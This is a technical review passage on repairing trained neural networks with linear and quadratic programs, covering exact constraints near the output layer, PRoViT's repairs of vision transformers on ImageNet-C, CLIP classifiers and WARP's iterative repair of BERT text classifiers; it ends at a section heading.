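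Layer normalization subtracts the average of a vector's components and divides by their standard deviation, then usually multiplies each component by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. Without the scale and bias, the vector (3, 1), with average 2 and standard deviation 1, becomes (1, −1). The vector (10, 1), with average 5.5 and standard deviation 4.5, also becomes (1, −1). Suppose a repair can change only the first component, through a weight in an earlier layer. Raising the component from 3 to 10 has no effect on the result, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the component's distance from the average. The tangent at 3 is flat, so the weight would have no effect in an LP built from it, yet lowering the component from 3 to 0 changes the result to (−1, 1). Longer vectors behave less abruptly, but each normalized component is still a linear expression in the edited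 weights divided by the square root of a quadratic one.

Attention causes two problems. It computes a score for each pair of positions by multiplying a query from one position by a key from the other, and separate weight matrices produce the queries and the keys. Suppose two tokens are represented by the numbers 1 and 2, with one query weight *q* and one key weight *k*. The second token's query is 2*q* and the two keys are *k* and 2*k*, so its scores are 2*qk* for the first token and 4*qk* for itself, a gap of 2*qk*. When both weights are 1, the gap is 2. Raising either weight to 2 makes the gap 4, but raising both makes it 8. An LP would need the two effects to add, which would make the gap 6.

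Keeping *q* at 1 removes the product, since the gap is then 2*k*, but softmax is still nonlinear. It turns the scores into proportions by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the second token gives itself a share of 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−2*k*</sup>). At *k* = 1 the share is 0.88, and the tangent there has a slope of 0.21. At *k* = 2 the tangent predicts an impossible share of 1.09, while the true share is 0.98.

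The value matrix in an attention layer produces the value vectors, which the layer adds up in proportions set by softmax. If only that matrix changes, the proportions stay fixed and the layer's output is exactly linear in the edited weights. But the output then normally goes through another normalization and a feed-forward layer with GELU, so the logits still aren't linear in the value matrix.

### Ways around the curves

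The simplest option is to change only the output layer, as the squirrel repair did. According to Nawas and colleagues, APRNN can't repair the encoder layers of a vision transformer, but it can repair the last layer with an ordinary LP. Their own method solves a smaller version of that LP.

To edit a deeper layer, the repairer can replace the curved functions with their tangents, solve for a small change, run the real network, and repeat with new tangents. Small steps help because the tangent's error shrinks roughly with the square of the change. For GELU at 0, an input change of 1 gives an error of 0.34, and a change of 0.1 gives 0.004. In *WARP*, Hsu and colleagues use a linear approximation of this kind to repair a layer inside a text classifier. Unlike an exact LP, this approach can't prove that a repair is impossible, because the real problem may have a solution even when the approximate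 one has none.

Sound bounds replace each curve with two straight lines, one never above it and one never below it. Between inputs 0 and 1, GELU lies between 0.5*x* and about 0.84*x*, so the tangent, which failed as a prediction, is still a valid lower bound. Passing these bounds through the network layer by layer gives a sound range for each output, though the range tends to widen with each layer.

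Ma and colleagues built their repair method, ProRepair, on such bounds. It changes early layers, checks each input region with the bounds, and splits any region that fails into smaller ones with narrower bounds. It repaired all 36 cases in their test of safety properties, while the best earlier method repaired 8. But they say this kind of verification only scales to medium-sized networks of about 100,000 neurons.

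The last option is to replace the functions that keep the repair from being a linear program. PRDNN does this for any differentiable activation function when the repair set is a finite list of inputs. It runs one copy of the network as usual, and each unit in a second copy uses the tangent at the first copy's value. For a GELU unit whose old input was 0, the second copy uses 0.5*x*, so if the repair raises that input to 1, the unit outputs 0.5. The guarantee is exact, but it applies to the two-copy network rather than the original transformer. The definition also covers differentiable functions of whole vectors, so in theory the same method should work for normalization and attention. However, Sotoudeh and Thakur tested it only on image classifiers and an aircraft network, and Tao and colleagues note that the code supports only piecewise-linear functions.

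Someone could instead replace GELU with ReLU in the trained model, but a unit with input 1 would then output 1 rather than 0.84. Such changes throughout the network would probably require more training, which repair is supposed to avoid, and the model would still contain layer normalization and softmax.

### How far exactness reaches below the output layer

In some language models, the second matrix of the last feed-forward layer, **U**, also allows an exact linear test. Only the final normalization and the output layer come after it. Suppose the final normalization is RMS normalization, which divides a vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared component) and multiplies each component by a learned scale. Suppose also that neither the normalization nor the output layer adds a bias. Meta's Llama models end this way, but GPT-2's final normalization adds a bias.

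At one position in the text, let **a** be the feature vector that enters **U**, and let **r** be the vector that the residual connection carries past the feed-forward layer. Neither depends on **U**. The vector that reaches the final normalization is

**z** = **r** + **Ua**

and it is linear in **U**. Let **g** be the learned scales, and let **d** be the vector **w**<sub>y</sub> − **w**<sub>c</sub> with each component multiplied by the matching component of **g**. The wanted token *y* then leads a competitor *c* by

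(**d** · **z**) / rms(**z**)

The denominator is always positive, because implementations add a small constant under the square root. Dividing by a positive number can't change a sign, so *y* leads exactly when

**d** · (**r** + **Ua**) > 0

which is a linear inequality in **U**. With one such inequality for each competing token, an LP can guarantee that *y* has the largest logit, even though the logits themselves aren't linear in **U**.

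For example, let **d** be (1, −1) and **z** be (1, 2). Then **d** · **z** is −1, so the wrong token scores higher. Changing **U** so that **z** becomes (2.5, 2) raises **d** · **z** to 0.5, and the right token scores higher. Its actual lead is 0.22, which is 0.5 divided by 2.26, the root mean square of the new **z**.

To guarantee a lead of at least *m*, the repairer needs **d** · **z** ≥ *m* · rms(**z**). This is a second-order cone constraint rather than a linear one, because it requires the length of one vector to be no greater than a linear expression. Such constraints are convex, and standard solvers handle them efficiently. However, normalization fixes the length of the vector, which limits the possible lead. In the example, no change to **U** can produce a lead greater than 2.

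The same derivation works for ordinary layer normalization without a bias, because subtracting the average is linear and the standard deviation, with the usual small constant added, is positive.

#### What a bias changes

If the final normalization adds a bias vector **β**, the lead gains a constant *B* = (**w**<sub>y</sub> − **w**<sub>c</sub>) · **β**. A bias in the output layer adds another constant, which can be included in *B*. The condition for *y* to win becomes

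**d** · **z** + *B* · rms(**z**) > 0

and the root mean square no longer drops out. Suppose *B* is −0.5 in the example. With **z** = (4, 2), **d** · **z** is 2 and the lead is 0.63 − 0.5, or 0.13. With **z** = (20, 18), **d** · **z** is again 2, but the lead is 0.11 − 0.5, or −0.39. Knowing **d** · **z** is no longer enough to tell which token wins.

How much this matters depends on the sign of *B*, which the repairer can compute in advance for each competitor. If *B* is negative, the bias favours the competitor and the condition is again a second-order cone constraint, which a solver can handle exactly. If *B* is positive, the allowed set isn't convex, but the repairer can instead require the stricter condition **d** · **z** > 0, which guarantees that *y* wins. This keeps the method sound but makes it incomplete.

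| Weights that change | Condition for the wanted token to win | Can a solver handle it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | Linear, and so is a required margin | Yes, with an LP or QP |
| Scales and biases of the final normalization | Linear, and so is a required margin | Yes, with an LP or QP |
| **U**, with no bias after it | Linear; a required margin gives a cone constraint | Yes |
| **U**, with a bias after it | Cone constraint if the bias favours the competitor; not convex if it favours the wanted token | In the first case; otherwise a stricter linear test is sound |
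| First matrix of the last feed-forward layer, attention matrices, earlier blocks | Nonlinear in general | No; needs tangents or sound bounds |

Each row assumes that everything else stays fixed. The second row holds because **z** / rms(**z**) is a constant vector when nothing below the normalization changes. But editing the scales and the output layer together would multiply one set of edited weights by the other.

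#### Several positions and very large matrices

No layer after **U** moves information between positions, so each position in a fixed text has its own constant **r** and **a**, and one program can include the inequalities for all of them. *FORGE* also states its quadratic program's exact margin guarantees for individual token positions. For text the model generates, the repairer must also choose which continuation the inequalities describe.

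The size of **U** is a practical obstacle. A matrix of 4,096 by 16,384 has about 67 million entries, and a single inequality can involve nearly all of them. A QP that minimizes the sum of squared changes doesn't have to solve for each entry separately. Each inequality limits a weighted sum of the changes to **U**, and the weights form the matrix **da**<sup>T</sup>, whose entries are the products of the components of **d** and **a**. The smallest solution is a weighted sum of these matrices, so the solver only has to find one number per inequality. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens still gives 99,999 inequalities at each position, although most of the competing tokens will score far below the desired one.

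#### Whether the last layers are the right ones to change

The exact methods favour late layers for mathematical reasons, but the evidence that these are also the best layers to change is mixed. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried ten layers of SqueezeNet, cut down to nine classes, with a repair set of 752 images. They found repairs in seven layers, proved that two had none, and ran out of time on the remaining one. In their runs with 400 images, repairing earlier layers could cause much higher drawdown. But on a three-layer digit classifier, repairing the second layer lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, while repairing the last lowered it by 5.9. The second-layer repair took 11 minutes, compared with 18 seconds for the last layer. Ma and colleagues argue for changing early layers because they think confining the whole correction to the last few layers makes the changes there too large.

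A late layer also can't distinguish two inputs if the earlier layers pass it the same values for both. If "Who runs the company?" and "Who ran the company?" produced the same **r** and **a**, every possible **U** would give them the same next token. Giving them different answers would require changing an earlier layer, where the exact linear test no longer applies.

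## Repairing the output layer of a vision transformer

Nawas and colleagues' 2024 method, PRoViT, repairs vision transformers by changing only the output layer, where the linear program is exact. They used it to repair transformers on up to 10,000 images at once.

### The standard linear program

The repairer runs every image in the repair set through the encoder once and stores its feature vector **h**. An image classifier's output layer usually adds a bias to each class as well, so the logit of class *c* is **w**<sub>c</sub> · **h** + *b*<sub>c</sub>. The unknowns are the new rows and biases of all the classes. For an image whose correct class is *y*, the LP requires

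**w**′<sub>y</sub> · **h** + *b*′<sub>y</sub> > **w**′<sub>c</sub> · **h** + *b*′<sub>c</sub> for every other class *c*

and it minimizes the size of the change, measured as either the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single one.

With *n* classes and feature vectors of length *p*, the repair problem has *n*(*p* + 1) unknowns, and the paper counts *n* constraints for each image. ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, has feature vectors of length 768, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a repair set of 700 images gives 769,000 unknowns and 700,000 constraints. Most of these have little to do with the repair. For example, a repair set of foggy traffic lights would involve the weights for every breed of dog.

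### Editing only the rows for the listed labels

Let *K* be the set of labels that occur in the repair set. PRoViT changes only the rows and biases of those labels. (The paper writes the matrix the other way round, so there they are columns.) For each image, the new logit of the correct label must exceed

- the new logit of every other label in *K*, and
- the largest logit that the original network gave to any class for that image.

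The proof that this is sound has two cases. If a competitor is in *K*, the first constraint ensures that the correct label beats it. If it is outside *K*, its row hasn't changed, so its logit is still at most the old maximum, and the second constraint puts the correct label above that maximum. The correct label therefore beats all 999 others, although the LP has no separate constraint for most of them.

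The reduced LP has |*K*|(*p* + 1) unknowns and |*K*| + 1 constraints per image. If the 700 images come from 14 classes, it has 10,766 unknowns and 10,500 constraints. Nawas and colleagues solved the reduced LP in 261 seconds and the standard LP in 28,115 seconds (nearly eight hours). The repaired networks were about equally good, with drawdown of 0.024% and 0.028%. Beyond 700 images, the standard LP ran out of memory on a machine with 384 GB. PRoViT repaired 2,000 images from 40 classes in 1,423 seconds.

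The saving shrinks as the repair set covers more classes. In another experiment, the 2,000 images came from 400 classes, five from each, which gave 802,000 constraints. On ViT-L/32, a larger transformer, the LP took 151,557 seconds (42 hours), even on a machine with about four times the memory.

#### What the extra strictness costs

The second constraint is stronger than the proof needs. It requires the correct label's logit to exceed the old maximum over all classes, but the proof uses this comparison only for classes outside *K*. Suppose a photograph of a traffic light gets a logit of 1 for "traffic light", 3 for "street sign" and 0.5 for everything else, and both of the first two labels are in *K*. Lowering "street sign" to 0.9 would correct the classification, but PRoViT requires "traffic light" to rise above 3. As written, the constraint also applies to images that the network already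 classifies correctly, so their highest logit must increase too. The constraint therefore raises the logit of the correct label for every listed image, which makes the network more likely to predict that label for other photographs.

The reduced LP has a solution whenever the standard one does, although Nawas and colleagues describe PRoViT as incomplete and say only that editing the rows in *K* is enough in practice. Suppose some repair of the whole output layer exists, and keep only its rows and biases for *K*. On every listed image, these already rank the correct label first among the labels in *K*. Adding a large enough constant to all the biases in *K* preserves that ranking and raises the correct label's score above the old maximum on every image. The stricter constraints can therefore make a repair larger and more harmful, but not impossible. PRoViT fails to find a repair only when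 fixing the images would require changing an earlier layer, or when the solver runs out of time or memory.

A repair of the output layer almost always exists when the repair set is small. In ViT-B/16, each class has 769 adjustable numbers, counting the bias. If there are at most 769 images, and no image's feature vector (with a 1 appended for the bias) is a weighted sum of the others, the solver can give each image any logits. With 10,000 images, whether a repair exists depends on how the encoder arranges the feature vectors. If the vector of a cat lay exactly midway between the vectors of two dogs, no output layer could classify all three correctly.

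### A repair that breaks a neighbour

A toy network with two classes shows how drawdown arises. Its output layer has the row (1, 0) for class 0, the row (0, 0.4) for class 1, and no biases. An image with feature vector (1, 2) belongs to class 1 but scores 1.0 for class 0 and 0.8 for class 1. It is the only image in the repair set, so only the row for class 1 can change.

Suppose class 1 must win by at least 0.1, so its score has to rise by 0.3. An LP that minimizes the sum of absolute changes puts the whole change on the second weight, because that weight multiplies the larger feature and so needs to rise by only 0.15. The row becomes (0, 0.55) and the score becomes 1.1.

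Another image, with feature vector (1, 1.9), belongs to class 0. Before the repair, it scored 1.0 for class 0 and 0.76 for class 1. Now it scores 1.045 for class 1, so the network misclassifies it. The LP has no constraint on this image. PRoViT has no preservation set and relies on small weight changes to limit such damage.

The repairer could add a constraint that class 0 must still win on the second image by 0.1. The smallest change to the row is then (−2.9, 1.6), whose absolute values add up to 4.5, thirty times the original 0.15. The two feature vectors are nearly the same, so separating their scores takes large changes of opposite sign to the two weights. Without a required margin, adding 0.11 to the second weight would classify both images correctly, though with margins of only 0.02 and 0.03.

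### The fine-tuning variants and the ImageNet-C tests

PRoViT has two other variants. One fine-tunes the output layer until the network classifies the whole repair set correctly. The other combines fine-tuning with the LP. It runs one round of fine-tuning, then uses the LP to correct any remaining misclassifications.

Nawas and colleagues tested all three on ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs with artificial damage such as fog or noise. They were motivated by the case of a self-driving car that misreads traffic lights and street signs in bad weather, so each repair set covers only a few labels. They took five photographs per label and made 100 versions of each, using four kinds of weather and lighting at five strengths and five rotations. Before repair, the transformers, ViT-L/32 and DeiT, classified 16% to 24% of these images correctly.

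They measured generalization on damaged versions of 45 other photographs per label, and drawdown on ImageNet's ordinary validation photographs. Each cell below gives drawdown and then generalization, in percentage points.

| Network and repair set | Fine-tuning all layers | LP | Fine-tuning the output layer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32, 2,000 images | 76.80 / 24.70 | 0.01 / 43.82 | 0.22 / 53.40 | 0.08 / 49.07 |
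| ViT-L/32, 10,000 images | Timed out | 0.02 / 31.69 | 3.24 / 36.20 | 0.74 / 37.76 |
| DeiT, 2,000 images | 81.51 / 36.18 | −0.01 / 44.76 | 0.28 / 54.33 | −0.01 / 50.01 |
| DeiT, 10,000 images | Timed out | 0.05 / 31.45 | 4.33 / 35.75 | 0.62 / 37.49 |
| ResNet152, 2,000 images | – | 11.28 / 52.90 | 77.92 / 56.58 | 77.87 / 55.94 |
| ResNet152, 10,000 images | – | 20.54 / 29.10 | 77.27 / 23.85 | 76.70 / 28.00 |
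| VGG19, 2,000 images | – | 1.03 / 50.14 | 56.01 / 52.92 | 45.97 / 52.68 |
| VGG19, 10,000 images | – | 1.86 / 22.22 | 38.47 / 21.35 | 40.51 / 24.92 |

On the transformers, the LP barely reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a drawdown of 0.02%, or a net loss of ten correct classifications out of 50,000. Fine-tuning the output layer generalized better but had a higher drawdown, and the combined variant's drawdown fell between the two. Fine-tuning probably generalized better because it keeps raising the correct label's probability on images it has already fixed, while the LP stops as soon as that label scores highest. The extra margin makes similar photographs more likely to be classified correctly too.

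In PRoViT's baseline, fine-tuning all the layers left both transformers with almost no accuracy. ViT-L/32 fell from 76.97% on ordinary photographs to about 0.2%. Plain fine-tuning doesn't always do this much damage. *X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline on six medical imaging tasks, where the loss ranged from 0.03 to 56.74 points. The near-total collapse in PRoViT's baseline may be partly due to its settings and the size of the repair sets.

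#### What the tests leave out

The 10,000 images in the repair set are all versions of 100 photographs. The LP's success shows that the encoder separates these versions by label, but it is weaker evidence that the encoder would do the same for 10,000 unrelated images.

The two test sets also omit damaged photographs of labels that were not repaired, such as a foggy photograph of a bus. The generalization set has damaged photographs of repaired labels only, and the drawdown set has undamaged photographs of every class. A repair that made the network classify every foggy photograph as "traffic light" could therefore score well on both.

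The ordinary validation photographs may also be too easy a test. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* that most such photographs lie far from any decision boundary, so an edit seldom changes their predicted labels. To test locality, they collected 2,071 images that were ambiguous for the original network. PRoViT's drawdown would probably be worse on such images, because a small rise in one logit can change the predicted label.

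One result supports Fu and Li's objection to judging a repair by the size of its weight change. In a test on DeiT cut down to 50 classes, the standard LP could change every row, while the reduced LP could change only 12. The standard repair lowered accuracy by 8.00 points, and the reduced repair lowered it by 0.92.

### Why ResNet152 and VGG19 lose more

ResNet152 and VGG19 are convolutional networks, which process images with small local filters rather than attention. Nawas and colleagues conclude that last-layer repair suits them poorly and leave the reason to future work. Their results suggest two separate effects.

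Fine-tuning caused the near-total collapse. Fine-tuning the output layer on 2,000 images from four classes left ResNet152 with an accuracy of 0.39%. A network that used only those four labels, and classified every ordinary photograph of those classes correctly, would score 0.40%, so the fine-tuned network had probably stopped using the other 996 labels. In the combined variant, a single round of fine-tuning did almost the same damage. The LP then searched for weights close to the fine-tuned ones, so it could not restore the lost accuracy.

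The LP alone did much less harm. VGG19 lost less than two points in every test, which is closer to the transformers' losses than to ResNet152's. ResNet152 lost 11 to 21 points, which still needs an explanation.

The sign of the features is one possible explanation. ResNet152 computes its feature vector by averaging the outputs of ReLU units, so no component is negative. If a repair adds positive amounts to the row of weights for "traffic light", the traffic-light logit rises or stays the same on every image. A vision transformer normalizes its feature vector as the final step, which leaves both positive and negative components, so the same change raises the logit on some images and lowers it on others. VGG19's features also come from ReLU units, but the network doesn't average them over the image, so more of them may be zero for any one photograph. This explanation would fit the order of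 the results, though the paper doesn't test it. A first test could measure how similar the feature vectors of unrelated photographs are in each network.

The convolutional networks also started with lower accuracy on the damaged images. That can't fully explain how much they lost, because VGG19 started lowest, at 7–9%, and lost far less than ResNet152, which started at 10–12%.

Editing a ResNet outside its output layer can also correct a small number of predictions with little damage to others. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) reports changing one ResNet50 prediction from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen" by disabling three of the network's components, with no change in the average margin on other images. This edit targeted one image, compared with thousands for PRoViT.

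### A search-based rival

*REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compared PRoViT with RepTran, a method that gives no guarantee. RepTran looks for weights in the feed-forward layer of the last block that seem to contribute to a given error. It scores each weight by how strongly its unit responds to misclassified images, how differently that unit behaves on correctly classified ones, and how much the weight affects the output and the loss. It then tries new values for the few hundred highest-scoring weights using differential evolution, a search that combines candidates from a population and keeps the better ones.

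The tests cover 18 kinds of error in a vision transformer, such as the class that the network most often fails to recognize. The repair rate is the share of these errors that the repaired network corrects on test images not used in the repair, so it measures generalization, not efficacy. The break rate is the share of test images classified correctly before the repair that are misclassified after it. RepTran's repair rate averaged 74.7%, and its break rate averaged 1.5%. The table gives the average percentage changes from RepTran's results for the PRoViT variants.

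| PRoViT variant | Repair rate | Break rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP | +1% | +22% | +90% |
| Fine-tuning | +10% | +20% | −84% |
| Combined | +5% | −20% | +51% |

Ishimoto and colleagues conclude that no variant was better on all three measures. The combined variant repaired more and broke less, but took longer. The LP also exceeded a 30-minute limit on five of the nine errors from Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes.

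To compare the methods on the same weights, Ishimoto and colleagues applied all three PRoViT variants to the last block's feed-forward layer, whereas Nawas and colleagues edited the output layer. The feed-forward layer has about 4.7 million weights, and each can affect the logit of every class, so PRoViT can't save work by editing only a few rows. On the output layer, fixing the missed photographs of a single class would involve 769 unknowns, and the solver would probably finish almost at once. The soundness proof doesn't carry over to the feed-forward layer either, because GELU and the final normalization come between the edited weights and the logits. Ishimoto and colleagues don't explain how their LP deals with them.

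The repair sets were also small, with at most 56 images. RepTran's search could check candidates against the many images the network already classified correctly, whereas PRoViT was given only the misclassified ones. The result can help someone choose a method for the feed-forward layer, but it is weak evidence about PRoViT's speed or side effects on the output layer.

Ishimoto and colleagues also count images that only one method broke, including an image only if the method broke it in all five runs. The count for the combined variant was between 48 and 199 in each group of tests, and RepTran's was usually below 20. But RepTran's search is random, so it may break different images in each run, and the count would leave those out.

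### Editors without a guarantee

Other researchers edit deeper layers of vision transformers and measure the outcome. They disagree about which part to change.

To choose which feed-forward layers to edit, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned different groups of three layers in ViT-B/16 on 100 photographs of volleyballs that the model had misclassified as basketballs. Layers 8 to 10 of the 12 gave the best balance of generalization and locality, and editing attention layers hurt locality. Within the chosen layers, a second network selects the weights to fine-tune for each image, between 0.8% and 12% of the model. They trained this second network on photographs with patches of unrelated pictures pasted on. It learned to select weights whose fine-tuning would restore the predictions for the original photograph.

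The test set has 2,354 photographs from Flickr that a stronger classifier labelled differently from the one under repair, plus 1,952 generated images with unusual styles or lighting. Each edit corrects one image. Most of the methods tested succeeded nearly 100% of the time on that image, so a point guarantee would have added little. The methods differed on generalization and locality. Editing fewer weights improved locality but worsened generalization.

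Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, find that attention influences a vision transformer's predictions more than the feed-forward layers do. Their editor identifies the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) most responsible for an error and removes the corresponding features. It then learns a matrix that adjusts the image's representation to protect other predictions. They report better generalization and locality than earlier editors. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since fine-tuning whole attention layers may cause widespread damage even if removing a few heads' features does not.

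#### A guarantee about what stays the same

X-Edit's guarantee concerns preservation rather than repair. Liu and colleagues first add noise to a misclassified medical image, then restore feed-forward layers' values from the clean run to see which layers do most to recover the right answer. They edit the top three. For each layer, they collect the class-token input vectors from 500 correctly classified anchor images. They then restrict the weight change **Δ** so that **Δk** = 0 for every anchor vector **k**, which keeps the layer's output for those vectors the same within a small numerical tolerance.

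In the toy network above, this rule would keep the score of the image (1, 1.9) exactly the same, which is more than correct classification requires. The change to the row for class 1 would have to be (−5.7, 3), nearly twice the size of the change that only kept the right class ahead by 0.1.

The guarantee also covers only the class token, not the final prediction. The image patches pass through the same edited weights without protection, so an anchor's prediction can still change if a later attention layer moves information from the patches to the class token. X-Edit doesn't guarantee its corrections either. On a set of skin images, it fixed 92 of 93 errors and lost 1.00 point of test accuracy, while plain fine-tuning fixed all 93 and lost 4.04 points.

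Yang and colleagues' editor did badly in the same test, fixing 77 of the 93 and losing 28.38 points, but they designed it to edit one image at a time and left batches to future work. On the task where fine-tuning lost 56.74 points, X-Edit fixed all eight errors and lost 4.25 points. That test set has only 141 images, so X-Edit's loss is six images.

### CLIP-style models

CLIP classifies images without a fixed list of classes. It has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To classify an image, it compares the image's vector with the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a traffic light" and picks the phrase whose vector is closest.

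For a fixed set of phrases, this comparison is an ordinary output layer with one row for each phrase. *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization* (2026) writes the classifier in this form to adapt CLIP to new tasks from a few examples. It combines several text vectors for each class, then applies a correction that mixes the logits of different classes. It proves that the correction lowers the correct class's margin by at most twice the largest change in any logit, since at worst the correct class's logit falls by that largest change and its strongest competitor's logit rises by the same amount.

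The same bound gives a quick check after any output-layer repair. If no logit of an image changes by more than 0.3, a prediction with a margin above 0.6 cannot flip.

PRoViT's LP would also work on a stored matrix of CLIP text embeddings, but the repair would apply only to the rows in that matrix. If it changed the row for "traffic light" and a user later asked about a "stoplight", CLIP would compute a new row with the unrepaired text encoder, and the old error could return. A repair that covers new phrases would need to change one of the encoders, and the logits are not linear in the encoders' weights.

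Some methods without guarantees modify the image encoder, where one change affects every phrase. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) disables attention heads that respond to misleading cues, such as a photograph's background, and strengthens features that matter for the task. On tests of background and gender bias, it reports a gain of more than 50% in accuracy on the worst-served group over other training-free methods. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) also suppresses selected heads, but by overwriting their attention proportions as the model runs, which leaves the weights unchanged.

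## Repairing a layer inside a text classifier

PRoViT could adjust many weights because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, each with its own row in the output layer. Many text classifiers have only two classes, such as positive and negative, so the margin depends only on the difference between two rows. With feature vectors of length 768, that difference has 769 adjustable numbers, including the bias, so a repair set of more than 769 texts may have no solution.

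Hsu and colleagues built WARP (April 2026) to get around this limit. It changes the dense layer just below the output layer, which multiplies its input by a 768 × 768 matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function. They tested it on BERT and on DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT, both of which classify whole texts. For text generation, they later returned to the output layer in *FORGE*, because that layer has a row for every token in the vocabulary, which gives the solver many weights to adjust.

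### One round of repair

The edited layer takes a feature vector **v** and outputs **h** = σ(**Mv** + **b**), where **M** is the layer's weight matrix, **b** is its bias, and σ is tanh in BERT and ReLU in DistilBERT. The output layer then turns **h** into two logits. All the attention and normalization comes before **v**, so editing the layer doesn't change **v** for a given text, and σ is the only nonlinearity between the edited weights and the logits.

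WARP replaces σ with its tangent. If **M** changes by **Δ**, the wanted class's lead over its competitor changes by approximately

(**w**<sub>y</sub> − **w**<sub>c</sub>) · (**s** ⊙ **Δv**)

where **s** lists the slope of σ at each unit's current input, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. Everything except **Δ** is a known number, so the expression is linear in **Δ**.

The matrix has 589,824 entries, but WARP restricts it to the form **Δ** = **PB**, where the columns of **P** are fixed directions and only **B** is unknown. These directions are the left singular vectors of **M** with the largest singular values, the output directions along which **M** stretches its inputs most. By default **P** has two columns, so in any one round the vector that enters σ can move only within a single plane, which is the same for every text. How far it moves along each direction depends on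 the dot product of **v** with the corresponding row of **B**.

This gives 2 × 768 = 1,536 unknowns per round. Hsu and colleagues report 3,072 and say this matches their LoRA baseline, which adds the product of two thin matrices to the same layer and trains both by gradient descent. Their count is right for LoRA, but WARP computes one of its two matrices from **M** instead of solving for it. WARP also picks new directions in every round, so its total change can extend beyond a single plane. The comparison with LoRA is therefore less controlled than they suggest.

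With only one direction, WARP has 768 unknowns per round, about as many as the output layer has, yet its repairs of DistilBERT still succeeded and generalized almost as well. This also weakens the case for moving down a layer. Hsu and colleagues didn't run a solver on the output layer for comparison, so it isn't clear that the extra unknowns were necessary.

Each round solves this QP:

minimize (ρ/2) · ‖**B**‖² + λ · Σ ξ<sub>i</sub>

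subject to

- predicted margin + ξ<sub>i</sub> ≥ 1 for each text *i* in the repair set
- predicted margin ≥ 0.3 for each text in the preservation set
- ξ<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0

The slack variable ξ<sub>i</sub> lets a repair fall short of its required margin, with a penalty set by λ. Hsu and colleagues used ρ = 2 and λ = 50. The preservation constraints have no slack.

### Why one round is not enough

Suppose a network has one tanh unit with weight *m*, and its margin is 2 tanh(*m*) − 0.5. At *m* = 0 the margin is −0.5 and the slope is 2, so the tangent line reaches a margin of 1 at *m* = 0.75. The true margin there is 0.77, because tanh flattens out. A new tangent at 0.75 gives a margin of 0.97, and a third gives 0.9994.

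WARP works the same way. After each QP it updates **M**, computes new slopes and directions, and solves again. It stops when the real network gives every text in the repair set a margin of at least 1, or after 300 rounds. In the main experiments the repair took four to six rounds and between 9 and 77 seconds.

An exact LP with APRNN's on-or-off constraints was possible in principle for DistilBERT, which uses ReLU. But in one of the experiments it would need 697,344 of these constraints, one for each of 768 units on each of 908 texts.

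The QP can also be infeasible. Because the repair constraints have slack, this happens only when the preservation constraints conflict with one another or can't be met within the chosen directions. Hsu and colleagues encountered an infeasible QP when they repaired BERT on one task with a single direction, and the resulting network classified only 1.2% of ordinary texts correctly. Their published algorithm has no step for handling this case, so a user would need to add one that restores the last good weights.

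That step couldn't rely entirely on the solver's own report. WARP uses the OSQP solver. *EIQP* (2025), which introduces a competing solver, tested OSQP on random QPs with contradictory constraints. OSQP missed some of the contradictions at its default settings, and it still missed some with stricter tolerances and a limit of 500,000 iterations.

### Fine-tuning before the repair

Some layers have little influence on the margin. For a two-class model, Hsu and colleagues measure this influence with

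κ = √(*q*<sub>1</sub>² + *q*<sub>2</sub>²)

where *q*<sub>j</sub> is how much the margin changes, according to the tangent, when the vector that enters σ moves one unit along direction *j*. If κ is close to zero, even a large change to the weights barely affects the margin, and the QP is hard to satisfy. DistilBERT started at about 5 and BERT at about 0.5. Hsu and colleagues explain the difference by how the models learned their tasks, since ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes this layer in BERT.

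To raise κ, they first fine-tune the layer and the output layer for up to 30 steps on eight separate examples, and keep the weights from the step with the highest κ. This raised BERT's κ to 1.31 on one task and 1.60 on the other. The fine-tuning also changed DistilBERT, whose κ was already high, because they always keep the weights with the highest κ. They report no results for the QP without this fine-tuning, so its benefit is hard to judge.

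Hsu and colleagues chose their test texts after the preliminary fine-tuning. The repair set contains attacks that the fine-tuned network misclassified, and the preservation and general sets contain texts it classified correctly. The general set therefore excludes any ordinary text that the network misclassified because of the fine-tuning, and the reported losses cover only the damage from the QP. The fine-tuning did introduce some errors, since the original models had correctly classified 12 of the 310 texts that WARP then repaired, including five of the 50 for BERT on one task.

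### The repair and preservation guarantees

Hsu and colleagues claim three guarantees for each repair: a margin of at least 1 on every text in the repair set, a margin of at least 0.3 on every text in the preservation set, and a radius around each repaired feature vector within which the label can't change.

The repair guarantee holds, but it comes from the stopping test rather than the QP. The theorem guarantees that every listed text has a margin of at least 1 if the procedure stops before its limit, because the procedure only stops early once this is true. The theorem doesn't ensure that the procedure will stop early, but it did in the main experiments, and all 310 texts passed.

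The preservation guarantee is only approximate. The QP requires a predicted margin of at least 0.3, but the actual margin can be lower, and the stopping test doesn't check the preservation set. On SST-2, a sentiment task, 798 of 800 preserved texts met the required margin for DistilBERT, and 786 of 800 did for BERT. All 1,600 kept their labels, as did the 400 in the other two experiments. Running the repaired networks on these texts therefore gave a point guarantee for their labels, but not for the margin.

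Hsu and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to the tangent approximation. But they report the lowest preserved margin as 0.300 in all four experiments, so to three decimal places, no text fell short. The solver could cause gaps this small. *OSQP* (2017), which introduces the solver, describes a stopping rule that accepts a solution once its errors are within a preset tolerance, so the solution can fall slightly short of a 0.3 constraint. A repairer who needs the full 0.3 could set the QP's constraint to 0.31 and add the preservation set to the stopping test.

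### The robustness radius

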